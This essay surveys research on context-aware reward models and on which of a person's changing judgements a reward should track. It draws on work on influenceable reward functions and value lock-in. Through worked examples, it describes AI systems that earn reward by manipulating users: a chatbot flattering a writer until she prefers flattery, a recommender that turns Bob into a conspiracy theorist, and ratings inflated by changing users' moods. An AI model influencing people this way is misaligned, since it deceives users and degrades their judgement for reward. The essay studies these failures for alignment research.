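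The typical model thus did only modestly better than one that ignored the stated preference. The models that scored below 50% on pairs were language models that graded each response from 1 to 10. They probably scored so low in part because they often gave both responses the same grade, which counts as an error.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the best pairwise score. Qwen3-235B, a general language model about 30 times larger, did almost equally well when it ranked the four responses together. But when Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice, the smaller model gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58.0% of the time, and the larger one only 16.3%. This measure is strict, because even swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a change. It also isn't enough to judge a model by, since a model that ignored the prompt would always give the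 same ranking.

The lower scores don't show that reward models became worse at using context after 2024, because the two studies tested them differently. In the older dataset, a context about nutrition often went with a response about nutrition, so a model could choose correctly by matching topics. In RMGAP, the four responses cover the same content in different styles. Zhou and Li also tested existing models without first training them on similar prompts, and such training had helped greatly in the earlier study.

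RMGAP has its own weaknesses. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the data by hand. We don't know how often people would pick the intended response, so we can't tell how close 49.3% is to the best achievable score. The preferences also cover only style, not facts about the user, such as whether they are a doctor.

### Learning a preference from past choices

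Users rarely describe their preferences in full, so some developers give the reward model several of a user's past comparisons, with the responses marked "chosen" and "rejected", and have it infer the rest. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the labels on the examples. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some examples without changing any text. They kept only the swaps where every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the opposite answer to the new question. A model that had learned the preference should then reverse its prediction.

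On average, the models reversed only 14.05% of the predictions they had originally got right. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably raise this rate, which rose from 6.8% to 9.0% in one dataset but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% in another.

The models made some use of the examples. On the simplest dataset, a small model's accuracy during training was 97.1% with the examples and 48.4% without them, but its accuracy on new questions was only 53.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on shortcuts such as the topics of a user's earlier questions. It may also have memorised which set of examples went with which answer, since each training item had its own sample of four comparisons from a pool of 100.

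The low reversal rate largely follows from the low accuracy. Suppose a model used the examples properly on one question in 15 and, on the rest, had a fixed preference that was right half the time. It would score 53.3%, and swapping the labels would reverse only 12.5% of its correct predictions. The measured rate on this dataset was 6.8%. The swap test is still useful because it shows that many of the correct predictions did not depend on the user's stated choices.

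Wang and colleagues' repair, called P-TTT, uses the past comparisons to adjust some of the reward model's weights for each user. For each comparison, the update is:

new W = old W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

W is a matrix of weights in the network, and k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected responses. The list v points in a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the size of the update. The update tends to raise the reward for responses similar to the chosen one and lower it for responses similar to the rejected one. The method needs no retraining for each user and was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the examples in the input.

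Swapping the labels changes the sign of k⁺ − k⁻ and therefore the sign of the adjustment. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single adjusted layer. Suppose the unadjusted model scores response A 0.3 points above response B, and the user's comparisons add 0.5 to that gap. With every label swapped, the gap becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the prediction reverses. If the unadjusted gap were 0.8, the swap would reduce it to 0.3 and A would still score higher.

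P-TTT reversed 77.81% of its correct predictions on average. Since the update formula nearly guarantees this behaviour, accuracy on new questions is a better measure of success. The table shows that accuracy for the smaller of the two models tested, which has half a billion parameters.

| Dataset | Simulated users in the test | No user information | Examples in the input | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
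| UF-P-2 | 2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 120 | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

The gain was largest with only two kinds of user, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. With four kinds, the gain over a model that knew nothing about the user was under 6 points. Another method that adjusts a few weights for each user reached 69.6% on the first dataset, so much of the improvement there seems to come simply from changing weights. The larger model in the study had only 1 billion parameters, and bigger models might follow the labels better without any repair.

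### Can response times help?

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue that a list of choices doesn't give a model enough information to infer the reward of a person unlike those in its training data. They propose also giving the model the time the person took to make each choice.

Their theory assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people with different preferences have different weights, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, infers the weights. It is reduced to one simple layer, which gives each example's features a plus or minus sign depending on the choice, averages them, and applies a fixed linear transformation to the result.

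This average depends nonlinearly on the person's weights. Doubling someone's weights makes their choices more consistent but doesn't double the average, since a response can't win more than 100% of the time. One fixed linear transformation can't correct for this nonlinearity for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that, for some populations, the system's predictions stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples.

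To describe response times, they use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While someone compares two options, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the score gap, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce quick choices. If we record a choice as +1 or −1, the model implies:

score gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

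For a gap of 2, the person picks the better option 88% of the time, so the average choice is 0.76 if the better option counts as 1 and the worse as −1. The average time is 0.19 in the model's units, and ½ × 0.76 / 0.19 = 2. The ratio of average choice to average time is proportional to the gap, so the simple transformer can recover the weights.

Many choices together reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction, just as the 75 to 25 split gave a gap of ln 3. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret the first result too broadly when they say that choices record only direction, which is true only of a single choice. Under the paper's assumptions, a standard logistic regression could recover a new person's weights from enough varied choices, so the proof shows a limit of this simple transformer rather than of choices. Response times could still be valuable when there are only a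 few choices.

In simulations, a small version of GPT-2 was right 92.5% of the time for people like those in its training data but only 69.4% of the time for a new type of person. Adding response times lowered the first figure slightly, to 90.5%, and raised the second to 87.5%. In real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices from a held-out group, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

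The theory also averages the choices and response times of many people who share the same weights, and a developer would usually not know which people those are. Comparing two snacks takes a second or two, but comparing two long chatbot answers requires reading them first, so the time depends heavily on length, reading speed and interruptions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

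### Following a preference where it does not apply

A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply a known preference in a situation it doesn't fit. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested this in eight language models, not reward models, that received a list of facts about the user. Each of the 1,227 items combines one stored preference and one request with two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't.

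In one item, someone at a market wants advice on which drink to buy, and their stored preference is to have coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand. In the first situation they can afford it, and in the second their wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, chose the right reply in both situations when given four options. When it wrote its own reply to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

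This pattern was common. When the models picked from four replies, they got both situations right for 23.6% to 66.4% of items, compared with 12.5% for random choices. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right for 3.6% to 18.3% of items and used the preference in both situations for 71.0% to 92.0%. The two tests are scored differently, so we can't compare these rates directly. However, for most of the items where the models had picked the right replies, they used the preference in both written answers.

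The written test may be somewhat harsh because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one choice if the user is alone and another if they have company, even though such advice can be sensible. Language models also wrote the situations and graded the answers.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with labels set by people. Ten language models wrote formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. The model with the lowest rate also applied only half of the preferences that did fit, so it was less responsive to preferences in general.

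Asking models to apply only suitable preferences worked well for some. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misapplied preferences from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable ones fell by less than 4 points. In PairPref, a stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers from 17.9% to only 26.8%. The results may differ because a joke in a loan application is plainly out of place, while the coffee item requires the model to work out what the credit on a wristband implies.

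These results suggest a risk in training reward models on data where context reverses the answer. In the pineapple dataset and RMGAP, the stated preference always applies. A reward model that follows whatever preference appears in the input could score perfectly on both and still reward the mistaken coffee advice. Researchers would need to test reward models on pairs of situations like those in PairPref to detect this.

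### Choosing which context to record

Before a reward model can use context, someone has to decide what to record. For the disk question, recording the asker's expertise may not be enough, because an expert may be asking on behalf of a parent who has never used a command line. Recording more facts leaves less data for each combination of them. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, so InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would average about 32 per combination. A network can share what it learns between combinations, but only where a fact has much the same effect in each.

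Annotators who judge responses to strangers' questions don't know the context either. Developers could invent a context and ask annotators to judge the responses with it in mind. The comparison would then be clearer, but the dataset would cover only the situations the developers had thought of.

Much of the relevant context is also private. The student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant might not want to tell a chatbot their family's income. A system that infers context from past choices doesn't have to ask, but it may infer something the user chose not to share. The user can at least read and correct the inference if it is kept in a written profile, but not if it is stored in the network's weights, as in P-TTT.

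Accuracy on synthetic contexts probably overstates how well the same models would use real ones. Pitis and colleagues removed ambiguous items and acknowledge that this made their dataset rather easy. Yoon and colleagues left out cases where people from different cultures might disagree. A real user's context is often incomplete, and parts of it may conflict, as when someone wants a thorough answer but has two minutes to read it. Even two beginners with the same disk, purpose and reading time may prefer different answers.

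## Which judgement should a reward represent when judgements differ?

A context-conditioned reward model could receive the date of a judgement, or a description of the user's state of mind, along with the prompt and response. It might then correctly predict that someone preferred one answer in January and another in July. But the developers would still have to decide which of these preferences the policy should satisfy.

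Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on her short stories. In January she prefers frank criticism to praise. The chatbot flatters her slightly more each week, and by July she prefers flattery. In September she enters a competition, and the judges point out faults that the chatbot never mentioned. Developers could base the reward on at least five different judgements.

| Judgement | In this case | Answer it favours |
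|---|---|---|
| At collection | Her choice in January | Criticism |
| Latest | Her choice in July | Praise |
| After the outcome | Her view once she has read the judges' comments | Criticism, if she accepts the comments |
| On reflection | The view she would reach with full information and time to think | Probably criticism |
| An agreed standard for the role | What writers, readers and others would accept as good feedback | An honest assessment, perhaps in a kind tone |

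Most people would distrust this user's July preference. But suppose another user starts out so anxious that she wants only praise, and months of gentle feedback make her confident enough to ask for criticism. Her latest judgement seems the better guide, and a reward based on her first one would hold her back. Neither using the first judgement nor using the latest one works for both users.

### When an AI system can change the person

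*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where an AI system's actions can change what a person prefers. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

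Reinforcement learning normally describes a task by the states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how the person judges what happens. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has two main parts:

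T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the reward for that step, as judged by the person in cognitive state θ

The action appears in the first formula, so the system can change the person whose judgement determines its reward. The second formula lets us score the same step from several points of view. For instance, both the January writer and the July writer can judge a flattering answer the chatbot gives in July.

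If one policy is best from every point of view the person could come to hold, developers can choose it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which judgement to use when scoring each step.

### One set of numbers, two stories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self.

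| Action | Score from ordinary Bob | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The best policy depends on whose scores count. Here are the totals over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob.

| Objective | Judgement that scores each step | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
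| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, ordinary Bob scores the first step −100, and the converted Bob scores the next two 100 each. Under final reward, the converted Bob also scores the first step, so the system earns 100 points for converting him. Both objectives reward the system for changing Bob, but initial reward does not.

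Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but a nudge gives her energy, and once she has energy she is glad of them. A trainer that maximises initial reward now leaves her on the sofa, while one that maximises real-time or final reward nudges her.

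The researchers don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it might be paternalistic. But anyone who would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana can't get both answers from an objective that uses only these numbers. The same problem arises with the flattered writer and the anxious one.

Real-time reward is appealing because it lets the person who lives through each moment judge it. Carroll and colleagues find that recommender systems that learn from clicks implicitly use this objective, and discounting old preference data has a similar aim. Initial reward is appealing because a system seems to have no incentive to change people's preferences if the changed preferences won't count. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2021 for this reason.

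The totals for real-time and final reward also assume that we can compare scores from different versions of Bob. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of the converted Bob's scores, so he gives conspiracy theories 0 and inaction −200. His choices stay the same because the gap between the scores is still 200. But showing conspiracy theories now totals −100 under real-time reward and 0 under final reward, so both objectives favour inaction. Bradley–Terry training learns only from the gaps between scores, so comparisons made separately by each version of Bob can't show which set of scores is right.

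Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another example, the person at first rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. But three steps of inaction earn 15, while influencing the person twice and then choosing inaction earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A chatbot that learns from ratings could earn more reward in the same way, by putting users in a mood to rate everything highly.

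### Eight objectives and a trade-off

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | By the person's current judgement of the next step only | Ignores later harm |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the judgements the person would have come to hold without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better in ways they otherwise wouldn't |
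| Constrained real-time reward | By current judgements, but the system may not alter how the person's preferences would have developed | Often permits little except inaction |
| Privileged reward | By one judgement that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

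In both Bob's and Diana's cases, all of these except privileged reward do nothing. ParetoUD is more useful when the different versions of a person agree on something. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

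A system that ignores a person's later preferences may still influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. Maximising the initial reward means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though his later self scores every step −10.

A system with a short planning horizon can still change the people who use it. A myopic recommender will show a clickbait headline that readers enjoy now, even though they may trust the site less afterwards. Flattery could change the writer in the same way. It earns immediate approval, so the chatbot could make her depend on it without any long-term plan.

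Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either restrict a system to help that is good from every point of view, which may mean it does very little, or make difficult decisions about which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting them wrong. Their examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

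### Waiting for the outcome, or for reflection

The best argument for hindsight feedback is that people learn from what happens. The competition judges' comments give the writer information she lacked in July, and the chatbot can't change them.

However, the chatbot may already have changed the person who gives the hindsight judgement. After months of praise, she might decide that the judges have no taste and value the chatbot's answers more than ever. In DR-MDP terms, hindsight corrects her information about the world, s, but the system may still have influenced the rest of her cognitive state, θ. Final reward has the same weakness, because the system has already influenced the person who gives the verdict.

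Some philosophers would instead use the judgement she would reach under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth defended such a view in 1952, and Richard Brandt described the ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004. Under his coherent extrapolated volition, a system should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This gives a reason to distrust the July preference regardless of its date, since the writer might not want flattery if she understood what it was doing to her stories.

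Nobody can observe this judgement. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the ideal conditions, or that a model could work out from ordinary choices what people would say under them. Developers could approximate reflection by showing the writer her January request, the July answers and the judges' comments, then asking her again. That would probably improve on a thumbs-up, but her answer might depend on how they presented the material, and she would still be judging with any tastes the flattery had given her.

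### Preferences as products of reasons and values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target. The two papers share an author, Micah Carroll, so they aren't entirely independent. In the later paper, the researchers challenge a group of assumptions they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

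They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. The writer may choose praise in July because she has decided that early drafts need encouragement, or because she believes the chatbot when it says her stories are ready to publish. The recorded choice is the same either way, but the second reason depends on a false belief, and the preference may disappear when she discovers the truth.

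They also argue that a person's values may not fit on one scale. Suppose the writer can't rank a kind reply, A, against a frank reply, B, so we give them equal scores. If we then correct a typo in A, the corrected version is better than A and must score higher than B. But she may still be unable to rank it against B, in which case no set of single scores can represent her view.

Separate scores for kindness, frankness and presentation avoid this problem. The corrected reply is at least as good as A on every score, while A and B each score higher than the other on at least one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such scores as one alternative. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another.

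One proposal is to replace the user's preferences with the standards of a good assistant or, for a narrower system, with criteria suited to its task. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The best argument for this approach is that it can separate an acceptable change of mind from a failure by the system. For example, a standard for writing feedback might require honesty about serious faults but leave the tone to the user. The flattered writer and the anxious one would then get equally honest feedback, and each could choose how gently the chatbot expressed it.

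But people disagree about what a good assistant does. Someone who writes only for fun may reasonably want nothing except encouragement, and a strict standard would override that wish. Annotators would also have to judge whether each response met the standard, and those judgements could change as much as preferences do. Even an agreed standard comes from particular people at a particular time, so it needs revision too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their paper a critical review and a research agenda, and do not claim a decisive argument for any of their theses.

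### What are annotators' judgements for?

The right judgement to use also depends on why the developers asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

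| Role | Who should judge | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Someone is probably wrong |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Opinion is divided, which is useful to know |
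| Authority | A random or representative group whose decisions the designers agree to follow | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The group needs a fair way to settle it |

If 60 of 100 annotators call a response offensive, a developer who wants to measure public opinion should keep the 60% figure. A developer who has let the group decide might instead follow the majority and treat the response as offensive.

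Which of these roles a judgement plays also suggests when to replace it. Labels that extend the designers' views become outdated when the designers change their policy. Evidence about a fact remains useful until the fact changes or better evidence appears, while evidence about public opinion can go out of date as quickly as a poll. Like a law, an authoritative decision should stand until a fair process replaces it, even if some of the people who made it have changed their minds.

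Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable role for each. The writer's July preference could determine the tone, since she has the best claim to decide how a chatbot addresses her. Skilled readers could judge whether the plot makes sense, because her approval is weak evidence that it does. A representative group could set limits on flattery for all users.

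This seems more promising than looking for one judgement that settles everything, but the dimensions can't be fully separated. A chatbot's tone can be so gentle that the user misses its criticism. Few projects would currently meet Coyne's conditions for authority. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, were not a representative sample of the people the model would affect.

### Governing how preferences change

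Two papers from 2026 focus on how judgements change rather than on any single judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants to practical goals, long-term identity and abstract values. It says AI systems should influence these layers only in ways that keep a person's values coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, limit manipulation, and leave the person more capable.

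Flattery satisfies the writer's immediate want but may conflict with her long-term ambition to write well. If her new preference depends on false praise, it is not well informed, even if she sincerely endorses it. The conditions can therefore conflict, and developers would need a way to measure each one and decide which matters most.

Kanwal and Tran don't treat all influence as harmful, since schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. A developer who banned all influence would prevent that result as well as Bob's conversion.

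Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build on Kanwal and Tran's ideas with a mathematical model of a whole population. Each user has values V, each user's assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, the values at each step are:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

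new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant learns about the user at rate λ, and the user adapts to the world at rate w. The assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate with strength α. Because that estimate comes from the user's past, the pull slows change. If E moves by a steady amount v at each step, the equations imply that the user's values eventually lag behind by:

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

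With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the values of a user without an assistant lag behind the world by 0.10. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 triples the lag to 0.30. If the assistant learns ten times faster, the lag is 0.12. If it never updates its estimate, the user's values move at half the speed of the world and the gap grows without limit. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and conclude that assistants that adapt over time may be preferable.

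This conclusion depends on how the model represents influence. The modelled assistant only pulls people back towards their past values, whereas flattery gives the writer a taste she didn't have before. An assistant that learned faster would notice her new taste sooner and might flatter her more. The researchers describe a related danger, which they call a trust trap. In their model, people use an assistant more when M is close to V, whether or not either is close to E. A user and an assistant can therefore drift away from reality together while the user keeps using the assistant. Because the model is deliberately simple and its population is simulated, researchers can use it to decide what to study but not to measure how large these effects are.

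Tomašev and colleagues also mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the January writer prefers criticism by 2 points and the July writer prefers praise by 3. With equal weights, praise wins by half a point, and criticism wins only if the January preference gets more than 60% of the weight. Weighting both preferences is less arbitrary than ignoring one, but someone still has to choose the weights and put the scores on a common scale. If future selves count, a system can also increase its reward by making the person easier to please later.

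### The case for keeping a snapshot

A developer could accept these criticisms and still prefer a fixed dataset. Other people can inspect it, check who supplied the labels, and retrain the reward model without a suspicious batch to see whether a behaviour disappears. A reward that changes with every user's reactions is much harder to audit. This advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because few outsiders can see the human preference data behind leading models.

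The strongest argument for a snapshot is that the policy can't alter it during training. If nobody records the writer's July preference, the chatbot gets no extra reward for making her prefer flattery. This protection matters most for systems that many people use every day, because even a slight incentive to change users could affect millions of them.

But fixed labels can still reward flattery. If the original annotators favoured agreeable answers, the chatbot may flatter the writer from the first day and change her tastes as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced them. They admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change. Still, the protection from fixed labels is limited, because when developers collect comparisons of a trained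 policy's responses, that policy can influence the next snapshot.

The natural way to handle changing preferences is to take new snapshots regularly, and this may be enough if preferences change slowly. The kidney-allocation study found only small losses in accuracy over several days, though we can infer little from that about months of chatbot use. Yearly snapshots would also serve the anxious writer poorly, because she would have to wait for the next one, and her change of mind would then be one label among thousands.

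Carroll and colleagues raise a deeper objection to renewal. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, so his new labels will confirm the change the system caused. The July writer would likewise favour flattery. This objection is strongest when a system's users supply its new labels, and weaker when the labels come from people who have never used it.

Developers could collect labels from both regular users and people who don't use the chatbot. Suppose the share who prefer flattering feedback rises from 30% to 55% among regular users, but only from 30% to 35% among non-users. A general change in taste might explain 5 points of the rise among users, leaving 20 that the chatbot may have caused. But people who enjoy flattery may be more likely to keep using a flattering chatbot, so a fairer test would randomly give new users a frank or a flattering version and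 follow both groups for months. As chatbots spread, people whose tastes they haven't influenced will become harder to find.
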